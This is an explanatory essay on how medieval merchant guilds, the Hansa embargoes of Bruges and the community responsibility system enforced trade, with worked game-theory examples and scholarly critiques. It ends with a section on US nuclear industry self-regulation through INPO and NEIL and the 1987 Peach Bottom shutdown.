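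Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds solved the problem. The guilds were organisations of merchants, often closely tied to their home town's government, and some supervised their members' trade abroad. Greif (2006), in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model again alongside the history.

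### How much a ruler loses when merchants leave

The model is a repeated game between a city and a large number of identical merchants. In each period, the merchants decide whether to come to trade, and the city decides which of them to protect, so it can rob one merchant and treat the next one well.

Suppose the trade of x merchants is worth (2,000x − x²)/10 a year. Each new merchant adds less than the one before, because he competes with the others for the same customers. The total peaks at 100,000 with 1,000 merchants, which is the efficient volume of trade. At that point the average merchant's trade is worth 100, but the last merchant adds only 0.1 to the total.

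The city taxes trade at 10 per cent and spends 8 per cent of the trade's value on protection, which leaves a profit of 2 per cent. If it fails to protect one merchant, it saves 8 per cent of the value of that merchant's trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, as before, losing 1 in every future year is equivalent to losing 9 today.

| Who stays away after the city robs one merchant | City's gain | City's loss |
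|---|---|---|
| The victim | 8 | 0.018 |
| The victim and nine who hear of it | 8 | 1.8 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 8 | 18,000 |

If only the victim leaves, the others take over nearly all of his business, and the city hardly notices. In general, bilateral reputation protects merchants only if

c × f(x) ≤ d/(1 − d) × (t − c) × x × f′(x)

Here f(x) is the total value of trade, f′(x) is the value one more merchant adds, t is the tax rate, c is the cost of protection and d is the discount factor. At the efficient volume f′(x) is zero, so the right-hand side is zero however patient the city is. In a smaller market each merchant adds more value, and the victim's departure can be enough to deter the city from abusing merchants. With these numbers, bilateral reputation can protect up to 714 merchants.

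Even if news of the robbery drives ten merchants away, the city loses less than it gained, although ten departures cost it more than ten times as much as one. In the model each merchant is vanishingly small, so the threat of leaving fails to deter robbery at the efficient volume of trade however fast news travels, as long as the number who hear stays proportional to the number robbed. But a real port had a finite number of merchants, and in the example 22 departures for each victim would deter the city from robbing anyone. The model also assumes that merchants cannot notice a colleague's absence and guess the reason. Greif accepts that well-informed merchants would have had less need of an organisation.

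Informal embargoes sometimes succeeded. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders a 10 per cent tariff instead of the 5 per cent that Islamic law prescribed. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he gave in. But the tariff fell on all the Jewish traders, so each had his own grievance. A ruler who robbed a few merchants would have had to worry only if the others left too.

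A guild that discovers the robbery can announce an embargo to everyone. The city then risks its entire trade profit of 18,000 to save only 8,000 by leaving all 1,000 merchants unprotected. It now has to consider the average profit per merchant, which is 18, rather than what it would lose if one merchant left.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) point out in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the contrast between the cases depends on the model's assumption that a city saves the average cost of protection, which is 8, when it abandons one merchant. If the city saves only the extra cost of protecting the trade he adds, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.018, so the victim's departure alone is enough to deter it. The original result returns if the city seizes the merchant's goods, because it then gains their value. The case for guilds is therefore stronger when cities confiscate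 goods than when they only fail to protect merchants.

### The temptation to break an embargo

So far the guild only announces embargoes. Merchants obey them because they expect the city to rob anyone who comes during an embargo. The city expects the embargo to continue whatever it does, so it has nothing to lose by robbing them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast find this implausible, because a city desperate for trade would surely try to welcome anyone willing to come.

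Once all the merchants have left, the first to return would bring trade worth almost 200, twice the average before the embargo. The city could save 16 by not protecting him but would lose future profits worth 36, so he could trust its promise of protection. Other merchants could make similar deals until 714 of them were back. The embargo would then deprive the city of only 8 per cent of its trade, a loss worth about 1,470, so robbing 185 or more merchants would be profitable.

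Breaking an embargo is an especially tempting form of second-order free riding because a merchant who does it can earn more than in normal times. Greif and colleagues conclude that guilds often needed power over their own members.

Genoa had the power to punish merchants who broke its embargoes. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa declared an embargo. Three years later a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest route home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

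Many guilds also controlled valuable privileges at home, such as a monopoly over the town's retail trade or an exemption from tolls. Greif argues that these privileges worked as a bond, because a member who defied an embargo could lose them. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, a merchant who went against the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other members, or ship his cloth with them. Anyone who ignored this ban owed a fine of 5 shillings, so the rules also penalised members who failed to punish him.

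### German merchants leave Bruges

Bruges, in Flanders, was one of the great markets of northern Europe. From 1252 German merchants had extensive privileges there and ran a trading post called the Kontor, which any German merchant who came to the city could join. Its aldermen could organise the merchants to leave together, but they could not punish a merchant in his home town or stop other Germans from arriving to take over the trade.

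In 1280 the German merchants in Bruges complained of maltreatment and moved their business to Aardenburg, along with most other foreign merchants. They returned after two years with a new agreement. According to Greif, Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but ignored its promises to the Germans. The Germans left for Aardenburg again in 1307, this time alone, and by 1309 Bruges had agreed to respect their privileges. It kept this agreement for decades.

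Greif thinks the second embargo worked better because the German towns had learned to discipline one another. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, the towns stopped exporting grain and other food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor.

These towns became the core of the Hansa, a loose association of trading towns with no common ruler. Around 1350 it fell out with Bruges, which would not compensate German merchants for goods they had lost in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa's first general assembly, or diet, took control of the Kontor, and in 1358 the Hansa declared an embargo on all of Flanders.

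This time the merchants moved to Dordrecht, in Holland. *Oost-Pruisische kooplieden vroegen subsidie tegen Brugge*, a Dutch article on the dispute, notes that Dordrecht lay on their coastal route, which presumably made it cheaper to stay away from Bruges. Most of the merchants who took part could expect no compensation, since it normally went only to those who had lost goods.

The Hansa threatened any town or merchant that disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering privileges to Cologne, a Hansa member, and Kampen, a non-member. Cologne refused and Kampen accepted. Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, add that merchants from some Hansa towns smuggled goods into Flanders.

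The embargo worked, although some trade got through. Grain became scarce in Bruges, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all of the Hansa's demands. They also paid compensation. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) gives figures ranging from 1,800 to 5,590 Flemish pounds. The Germans then returned to Bruges, and their new privileges described the city's duties in great detail to leave less room for argument about what counted as a breach.

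The Hansa's next large embargo went less smoothly. In 1378 the Bruges authorities arrested German merchants who were preparing to leave and confiscated their goods. The Hansa declared the embargo in 1388, after negotiations over compensation failed. The Prussian towns had no direct stake in the quarrel and refused to join. They obtained special concessions and traded with Flanders throughout, and the Hansa chose not to expel them. The Hansa dropped many of its demands, but in 1392 it obtained 11,100 pounds for the events of 1378.

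### Guilds as monopolies

Dessí and Ogilvie think that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. Most guilds were local and never dealt with a foreign ruler. They paid their own rulers for the right to keep competitors out of trade, many of whom were craftsmen, women, Jews and migrants. Guilds also caused much of the violence they supposedly prevented. For example, the Venetian and Genoese guilds fought each other in Acre in 1256 and 1257, and local guilds attacked foreign merchants who threatened their privileges.

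This view has to explain why rulers allowed guilds to form. Greif and colleagues had argued that a powerful ruler was unlikely to help foreign merchants organise against him unless he gained from the extra trade. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that guilds made trade easier to tax. Suppose a tax on local trade could raise 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, both equally likely, and the ruler cannot tell which it is. A dishonest tax collector can report a bad year every time, hand over 40 and keep the other 60 in good years. A guild can instead pay the ruler 30 in advance and 40 after the trading season, so he always receives 70, the average of the two amounts. The collector is too poor to pay in advance, but merchants can pool their capital, and in return the ruler gives them a monopoly.

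The cartel theory fits the many payments that guilds made to rulers. It has more trouble explaining why trade sometimes grew after a security agreement, since a cartel would be expected to restrict trade. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. It more than doubled after a 1161 agreement that protected Genoese property and lowered customs duties only slightly. Still, one agreement cannot establish that the threat of a guild embargo made merchants safe. Dessí and Ogilvie point out that Italian merchants also relied on their home navies. When the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him.

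Their strongest objection to the embargo model is that a large port usually had several rival foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading. In the earlier example, a guild with 300 of the 1,000 merchants could remove only 9 per cent of the city's trade by leaving, because other merchants would take over most of its business. It would have more power if it sold something that nobody else could supply. The grain shortage in Bruges suggests that the Hansa was in this position.

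Even if Dessí and Ogilvie are right about why guilds formed, a guild could still use an embargo to protect its members. Their argument matters more for judging who benefited, because the privileges that gave members a reason to obey their guild also harmed the people it kept out of trade.

### Embargoes without internal discipline

The historical evidence that guilds could discipline their members is fairly weak. According to von der Fehr and Harbord, Bremen is the only town the Hansa expelled for refusing to join an embargo. Its merchants had their own connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England, and the town did not ask to rejoin until 74 years later.

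Expulsions might also have been rare because the threat worked. *'To his utter undoing in this world'* (Zoomer, 2024) finds that Hansa merchants in London and Bruges seldom took disputes with one another to outside courts, which the Kontore forbade on pain of fines or expulsion. The merchants valued their privileges, although the Hansa also offered them its own mediation. But the Prussian towns openly defied the embargo of 1388 and kept their membership, which is hard to explain if expulsion was a serious threat.

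Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that guilds could manage without punishing members who broke embargoes if they restricted their membership and demanded compensation. In their model, the guild calls an embargo only when the city has robbed a member, and lifts it as soon as the city pays. A city that saved 8 by leaving one merchant unprotected would owe him about 8.9 the following year, which is worth 8 today, so it would gain nothing.

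The prospect of a settlement also changes how the city treats embargo breakers. A lone merchant who arrives during the embargo is worth about 40 to the city if it trades honestly with him from then on, while bringing the guild back is worth 18,000, less the compensation. The city therefore plans to settle, after which it will not need the embargo breaker. It leaves him unprotected to save the cost, since the guild will not retaliate on his behalf. He foresees this and stays at home. In the example, the same is true even if the city has robbed all 1,000 members and 714 merchants offer to break the embargo together. The city would get about 19,200 by robbing them and then settling with the guild, compared with 18,400 by trading honestly with them for good.

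This explains why a ruler would pay to end an embargo and why a guild might not need to coerce its members, but it does not fit what happened in Flanders. Bruges courted embargo breakers in 1358, and after the settlement the Flemish rulers gave extensive privileges to the two most important, Kampen and Nuremberg. The Prussian towns also traded with Flanders throughout the later embargo. Merchants who remembered this had little reason to fear that the city would rob them if they came. The Hansa's embargoes seem to have depended largely on whether each town saw an advantage in joining and whether the towns that joined could withhold enough trade to hurt the target.

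Restricting membership also brings back the problem of monopoly. Each member's trade is worth 100 on average with 1,000 members but about 129 with 714, so members would prefer a small guild. They could not gain by going below 714, because the city could then credibly offer protection to outsiders. Unless a rival guild was ready to replace it, the guild would settle on 714 members, the number that bilateral reputation could protect without a guild. The other 286 merchants, whom an embargo threat could have protected, would be shut out of the city's trade.

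## Collective liability in medieval trade

A guild embargo could protect merchants from a ruler who robbed them, but most merchants abroad had the more ordinary worry that a customer would not pay. Suppose a cloth seller in town B gives credit to a buyer from town A, who goes home and never pays. B's court has no power in A, and the merchants who run A's court have little reason to side with a foreigner against one of their own.

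In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif (2006) argues that much of Europe solved this problem by making each town answer for its members' debts, a form of collective liability he calls the community responsibility system.

The unpaid seller complains to B's court and shows it the debt contract. If the court believes him, it demands compensation from A's court. Until it gets an answer, it may hold the goods of every merchant from A who is in town. A's court makes its own inquiry. If it agrees that the buyer defaulted, it fines him and sends the money to B's court, which pays the seller and releases the goods. If A's court refuses, B's court keeps the goods and B's merchants stop lending to anyone from A.

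### When a town makes its own member pay

Suppose the buyer owes 110, including interest. Complaining costs the seller 3 and investigating costs B's court 2, so B demands 115. A's court spends 5 on its own inquiry and fines the buyer 120 to cover the demand and the inquiry. He pays 10 more than if he had paid on time, so a buyer who expects the fine pays his debt.

A's court must be willing to impose it, though. Greif assumes that the court wants to maximize the total income of the town's members, including the defaulter. Satisfying B then costs the town 120, while if the court refuses, the town loses its future trade with B and any goods B has seized. As before, a profit of 1 in every future year is worth 9 today.

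| A's yearly profit from trade with B | Value of that trade today | A's goods held in B | Cost of refusing | What A's court does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 30 | 210 | Makes the buyer pay |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 75 | Protects him and loses the trade |
| 5 | 45 | 80 | 125 | Makes him pay, narrowly |
| 20 | 180 | 0 | 180 | Makes him pay |

When goods worth 30 are at stake, A's court punishes its own member only if trade with B brings in at least 10 a year. If it brings in less, sellers in B should not give credit to anyone from A. The court might also favor some members, so trade might have to bring in more than 10 a year before it would punish a defaulter with friends on the council.

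Seizing goods matters most when there is little trade to lose. Once trade has grown, the threat of losing it is enough, and towns can avoid letting seized cargo spoil in a warehouse. The records fit this prediction. Florentine treaties of the twelfth century included the threat of seizure, but by the early fourteenth century Florence normally gave foreign merchants a month to leave before seizing their goods. A German law of 1231 required a grace period throughout the Holy Roman Empire.

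B's court must also resist the temptation to invent a default and keep the goods. If lending to A's merchants earns B 12 a year, worth 108 today, B would not gain by stealing goods worth 80, but it would gain by stealing goods worth 150.

Collective liability also makes it possible to lend to merchants who are close to retiring. A man about to retire has no future business to lose, so the threat of a bad reputation cannot make him pay his last debt. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to him in his last year. He then has no future credit to lose in the year before, so they will not lend to him that year either, and the same reasoning rules out lending in every earlier year. But his town also has younger merchants who still need credit in the lender's town, and its court will fine him if he defaults in order to protect their access to it.

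### How this differs from a boycott

To boycott a cheat, each merchant has to know who he is and what he did. Under the community responsibility system, outsiders punish the cheat's whole community, which is left to punish him. If a merchant from community A cheats someone from community B, merchants in B need to know only that A's court has refused to pay. A's court deals with the cheat himself, and it can question his neighbours and take his property.

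The default did not harm A's other merchants, but once B seizes their goods, they want the debt paid as much as the seller does. They also cannot leave the punishment to one another, because a single court acts for all of them. This avoids second-order free riding, but only in a group that can force its members to pay.

B's merchants might still be tempted to break the ban and lend to someone from A during a dispute, as some merchants broke the embargoes of Flanders. In Greif's model the temptation is weak because, while the dispute lasts, A's court will not punish anyone who defaults on a lender in B.

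### Lending to strangers

A lender in B needed to know a borrower's name and town, and to be able to prove the debt if it went unpaid. He did not need to know whether the borrower had been honest in the past, expect to meet him again, or be able to warn other lenders about him. Kallioinen (2020) similarly writes in *Long-Distance Trade in Medieval Europe* that confidence in a town could take the place of a personal relationship with each of its merchants.

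Debts were fairly simple to prove. A borrower normally took back the written contract when he paid, so a contract still in the lender's hands suggested that the debt was unpaid. An agent's misconduct was harder to prove, and Greif finds no evidence that towns applied collective liability to it. The system would not have helped a merchant in Fustat who suspected his agent in Palermo of cheating him.

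A merchant's name was hard to establish because forged documents were common, most commoners had no surname, and a cheat could use a different name at the next fair. Merchants from the same town therefore vouched for one another. They travelled together, often lodged in a house of their own, and witnessed one another's contracts. This let a foreign court find the right man later, which also made him creditworthy.

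### When two courts disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that both courts find out the truth, but real courts could honestly reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This happened most often when one party had died, the debt was old or the contract was unclear.

Neither court can always defer to the other. If A paid whenever B asked, B could profit from false claims. If B dropped the matter whenever A denied the debt, A would deny every debt. A disagreement therefore has to leave both sides worse off, and in an extended version of Greif's model the towns stop trading for a limited time, then resume. These stoppages are needed to keep the towns honest, even though nobody in this version deliberately cheats.

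In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa over money she said the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request. Greif reads such a refusal as a disagreement between courts, although Pisa may just have been protecting the heirs. A 1214 treaty between the two cities had already provided for retaliation if their judges could not agree. Retaliation usually ended with an announced suspension, whether or not the debt had been paid in full. Greif takes this as a sign that retaliation was meant to give courts the right incentives, since people who wanted revenge would presumably have held out for the money.

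### Charters, letters and treaties

Greif's evidence that towns used the system comes mainly from England and Florence. In the early 1130s King Henry I allowed Londoners whose debtors had not paid to seize property in the city from people of the debtor's borough, village or county. By 1256 towns with 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures, counting only towns that had at least 5,000 people in 1300. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 mention the practice.

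Towns also punished their own defaulting members. The charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272) required a defaulter to compensate any fellow townsman whose goods had been seized because of him, or lose his property and his place in the town. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor out of their own funds and then charged the debtor double. Florence could sell a defaulter's property and banish him.

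Records suggest that towns applied these rules. Greif finds 36 disputes, seizures or breaks in trade involving Florence and as many as 25 other cities between 1280 and 1298. Of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333, 59 explicitly mention collective liability. The letters are better evidence that officials took the threat seriously than that it supported lending, because only about a quarter concern commercial transactions and the rest concern stolen goods and disputed tolls.

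### The dispute over the Champagne fairs

Greif treats the Champagne fairs as a leading example of the system. In his account, the fair authorities gave up legal power over visiting merchants, who remained subject to the laws of their own towns. Rules of 1260 allowed the authorities to ban a defaulter from the fairs, and to ban his compatriots too if their home courts did not make him pay.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reject almost all of this. The counts of Champagne, the towns and the Church all had courts that could judge visiting merchants. In 1245 the count exempted some Italian and Provençal merchants from the jurisdiction of the ordinary fair officials, but he put them directly under his own. Only Italians and Provençals ever had consuls at the fairs who could judge disputes, and those consuls could judge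 only disputes within their own group.

Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the fairs used collective bans after about 1260. A creditor could ask the fair-wardens, who were the count's officials, to write to the authorities where the debtor lived. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could threaten to exclude everyone under those authorities from the fairs. But the fairs had been Europe's leading market since about 1180, and only two bans from before about 1260 appear in the records. One concerned a debt to a prince and the other a breach of safe conduct, so neither enforced an ordinary contract between merchants.

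Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid before 1260 because a defaulter would have had to stay away from the fairs for good or face the courts there. Greif thinks that excluding one man was too weak a threat, since he might be about to retire or could send an agent in his place. Eighty years of thriving trade suggest the threat was strong enough for most merchants.

The bans that followed also had limited force. Florence told the wardens in 1296–8 that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt, and London put them off for seven years. In 1299–1300 the wardens asked London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to exclude the merchants of London, whose only connection with the debt was that their mayor had refused to collect it.

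Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the bans fell on places whose courts had failed to act, not on communities of merchants. This counts against Greif's description of who ran the system, but the London case still follows his logic, because the wardens threatened innocent merchants to make a court act. Another difficulty, raised in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, is that Champagne had no substantial merchant community of its own. Towns in Greif's model can retaliate against each other's merchants, whereas the fairs depended on their importance as a market and on the French king's influence. Greif had also noticed that Champagne lacked such a community, but he thought this was an advantage, since a fair with no merchants abroad could judge foreigners without fear of retaliation.

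The critics make the stronger case about Champagne before 1260, but Greif's evidence from England and Florence does not depend on Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie themselves mention some Florentines who recovered a debt from a fair in 1292 by having their city put pressure on a Venetian court. Other regions may have handled disputes differently. Kallioinen thinks the many small towns of the Baltic relied on conciliation between communities, in which town councils settled merchants' disputes by writing to one another.

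### Group reputation in the laboratory

A town's members knew a lot about one another's dealings and could punish one another. Documents cannot easily show which of these advantages kept merchants honest. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, Kimbrough and Rubin (2015) separated the two in an experiment.

Kimbrough and Rubin divided players into groups and had them play a trust game similar to Hajikhameneh and Rubin's. Players met new partners at random and knew only which group a partner belonged to. One person's dishonesty could therefore make others less willing to trade with the rest of the group, much as a defaulter from A made life harder for everyone else from A. Kimbrough and Rubin varied whether the groups shared information about their members' transactions and whether members could punish one another.

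Sharing information increased the later gains from trade for groups that behaved well early on and reduced them for groups that behaved badly. This helped good groups stay good, but it could also leave a group stuck with a bad reputation. The threat of punishment within the group was enough to discourage bad behaviour.

This supports Greif's emphasis on A's court, since a town that only knew about its cheats would have been in a weaker position than one that could fine them. But Kimbrough and Rubin gave the players their power to punish, whereas a medieval town had to build a court and be willing to use it against one of its own residents. The experiment does not establish that seizing other people's goods would have made a town willing to use its court this way.

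### Penalising the innocent

The obvious objection to collective liability is that it takes property from innocent people. A merchant from A could lose his cargo over a debt he had never heard of, owed by a man he could not control. Students were also at risk, though they had no part in these credit dealings, and some asked for immunity in Bologna in 1155 and in Florence in 1171. Around 1300, Dordrecht guaranteed its ruler's loans, and *Prison bound* describes how the city's travelling citizens served as collateral and suffered reprisals.

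One reply is that the loss should end up with the person responsible. B's court returned the goods when A paid, and charters like those of Leeds and Pontefract required the defaulter to compensate his neighbours. Grace periods gave merchants time to get their goods out. But goods could still spoil while a court held them, a defaulter might be bankrupt or have fled, and when two courts disagreed there might be no defaulter to pay anyone back.

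Another reply is that the innocent merchant benefits from the same rule, because without it nobody abroad would lend to him. Suppose that 20 merchants split A's yearly profit of 20 from trade with B equally, and that this trade would not exist without collective liability. Each is better off under the rule as long as other people's debts cost him less than 1 a year on average. This is a good answer to a merchant who regularly buys on credit, but a student who faces the same risk gets nothing in return.

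Greif argues that the modern habit of accepting only individual responsibility came out of a long European history that other places did not share. That is a reason not to dismiss collective liability outright, but it does not make a particular seizure fair. Greif also notes that an individual merchant never agreed to the liability. The case for collective liability is stronger when people join a group by choice, share in the benefits and have some say in how the group disciplines its members.

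### Why towns gave it up

In the late thirteenth century, towns and kings tried to abolish collective liability for debt. Greif thinks the system had undermined itself, because the trade it encouraged made towns larger, more numerous and more divided.

In larger towns, people could more easily lie about where they came from. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held some Leicester merchants liable for a debt of Thomas Coventry, though they said he had never belonged to their town. Coventry then appeared, admitted that he was from Leicester and sued his accusers for damaging him with a false charge. The accusers replied that the court had no power to judge them because they were Londoners.

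English creditors could avoid such arguments by registering a debt with the royal chancery, which allowed them to claim the debtor's own property. Registration was expensive, and the rolls contain only one registered debt for 1257 and four for 1269, but 43 for 1271. The jump fits Greif's account, though a single year is weak evidence. In Italy, defaulters increasingly fled their home cities, and between 1254 and 1298 Florence signed at least twelve treaties that let other cities detain defaulters who had fled Florence.

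Reprisals were also costly. Between 1302 and 1314 Florence granted at least 36 rights to seize foreigners' goods, and other communities retaliated at least six times. In 1296 some Florentine merchants who needed to travel through Bologna offered to pay a toll on their own goods to settle a dispute that probably did not involve them. Florence apparently did not consider the dispute important enough to pay for a settlement itself.

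The burden fell unevenly within each town. Rich merchants gained little from collective liability because they could borrow on their own names and offer property abroad as security, but foreign courts would seize that property. After these merchants took control of Florence, they negotiated treaties to end collective liability for debts, and in 1279 Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it. Italian cities continued to retaliate over robbery and other abuses of property, which protected rich merchants' goods abroad. London's merchants had secured even better terms in the 1130s, when they became exempt from seizure but kept the right to seize other people's goods.

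Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, explain the move from community enforcement to state courts differently. They argue that better ships and other changes in the costs and risks of long-distance trade altered the kinds of deals merchants made, and that the existence of courts weakens community enforcement. Their explanation is compatible with Greif's, since towns could have been growing more divided while trade was changing.

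The first Statute of Westminster abolished collective liability for debt in England in 1275. According to a second statute eight years later, lenders were growing poor because they had no quick way to recover their money. England then slowly built a system that let creditors pursue the debtor himself through royal courts. But more than a third of the London mayor's surviving economic letters from the 1360s still refer to collective liability.

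Collective liability survived in Germany into the fifteenth century because no ruler there was strong enough to provide a replacement. It existed alongside feuds, in which a creditor hired a lord with an army to make a town pay. *The economics of feuding in late medieval Germany* (Volckart, 2004) finds that the threat of a feud also helped people make believable promises. Feuding was an expensive way to collect a debt, and Frankfurt alone was involved in at least 229 feuds between 1380 and 1433.

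## Safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

An accident at one nuclear reactor in the United States can cost the owners of all the others money, and perhaps lead them to lose their permission to operate. Chemical companies do not pay for one another's accidents, but an accident at one damages the reputation of the rest. Each industry founded a safety programme after a disaster. The nuclear programme inspects its members, while the chemical programme at first let members assess themselves.

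### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's safety rules was not enough, and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. According to a contemporary account from the National Academies, an industry committee recommended a permanent institute to deal with problems in operating plants. The electric utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

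INPO has no legal power over its members and relies mainly on evaluating their plants. In 1991 its teams were visiting each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The teams apply standards stricter than the law and let each company decide how to meet them. INPO also rates the plants and shows the ratings to the members' chief executives in private. An executive whose plant is rated lowest has to face colleagues who know the rating and who would also suffer if the plant had an accident.

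The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, can fine their owners or shut the reactors down. Its resident inspectors must read INPO's evaluations, but they may not take copies or base regulatory action on them. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

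INPO does not publish its evaluations. It argues that plant staff would be less frank if it did, and that companies worried about criticism would aim only to satisfy the law. This is plausible, but the secrecy leaves the public with less information. INPO also sends its members confidential warnings about faults that might occur at other plants. About 12 times in two years, the NRC dropped a public notice because INPO had already told the industry. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

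Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's work. Critical Mass, a campaign group, obtained what it said were confidential INPO findings and argued that they showed a worse picture than the NRC's. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported the NRC's reply that INPO looks at more than safety and would naturally list more problems.

### Shared liability and mutual insurance

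Each reactor owner must carry insurance to compensate people harmed by an accident. If the damages exceed that insurance, the federal Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all the other large reactors contribute too, up to a limit for each reactor.

The owners also insure their property together through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of buying electricity elsewhere while the plant is out of action. A large claim therefore uses money that belongs to the other utilities.

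Suppose 100 owners, each with one reactor, would share an accident loss of 1,000 equally. One owner can save 5 by neglecting maintenance, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The expected loss rises by 10, but the careless owner bears only 0.1 of this, so it gains 4.9. (A real owner has more reason to be careful, because insurance would not cover everything it lost with its own reactor.) The other 99 owners lose 9.9 between them, or only 0.1 each, so none would pay much to investigate alone.

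Together, the companies would gain from hiring an inspector for anything less than 9.9, which is roughly what they do through INPO. Members pay for inspections in advance, so no company has to decide after a breach whether to pay for an investigation. This removes much of the second-order free riding, although somebody still has to make a careless owner act on the inspectors' findings.

Refusing to deal with the owner of a poorly run plant would not protect the other owners, since they would still owe their share of the costs after an accident. They need that owner to run the plant better or stop running it.

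Insurance can make this harder by reducing an owner's losses. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article mainly about insuring AI developers, that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. NEIL gets its information from INPO. For example, NEIL made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, and the company agreed in 1984. Such a company cannot easily hide a bad evaluation from its insurer. It also cannot easily do without insurance, because federal rules require reactor owners to insure their property. A 1987 rule raised the required amount, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988).

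Nuclear plant owners would have reason to watch one another even without shared insurance. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which also studied other dangerous industries, observed that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept nuclear power from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. Companies that had nothing to do with the accident lost the chance to build reactors.

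### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down both reactors at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. There had been no accident, so other utilities suffered little direct harm, except the plant's co-owners, who lost its output.

INPO had been complaining about the plant for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The letter is in the public record because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

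In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they put it in category 5, the lowest, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were so defensive when they met the inspectors that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it. Pate also went to Philadelphia to speak privately with Everett and Austin. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and moved the plant up to category 4.

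The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was applying pressure at the same time. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, which it blamed partly on complacency. The commission's chairman met Everett in November. Neither the regulator nor the industry had achieved much by then.

INPO did not discover the sleeping either. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping and told the company's managers, and when that failed they told the NRC.

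After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO for help, and INPO set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In June the panel told the company's leaders that they were failing to accept responsibility. In August the company sent a recovery plan to the NRC without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. Pate then told the board committee that the plan might well get the reactors running again, but that head office had not changed and the improvements were unlikely to last.

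The NRC reached a similar view. On 11 September one of its senior officials complained to a panel member that the plan blamed everything on the operators. The company's leaders received this warning, but three days later they still told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), the chairman said that the plant would not restart soon and gave them what his spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from the chairman.

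INPO put Peach Bottom back in category 5 that month. In October two executives from other utilities joined an INPO team that examined the head office. Everett asked the team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to let INPO see its interviews with staff about the sleeping. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager read the file a few days later. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when operators fought with rubber bands and balls of paper. Pate concluded that the situation had been worse than the company had admitted.

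In his January letter, Pate called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and put the main blame on head office. The company had removed the plant manager and many of the shift staff, but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate wrote that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear business would not be enough. He supplied a copy of the letter for each director and asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior management.

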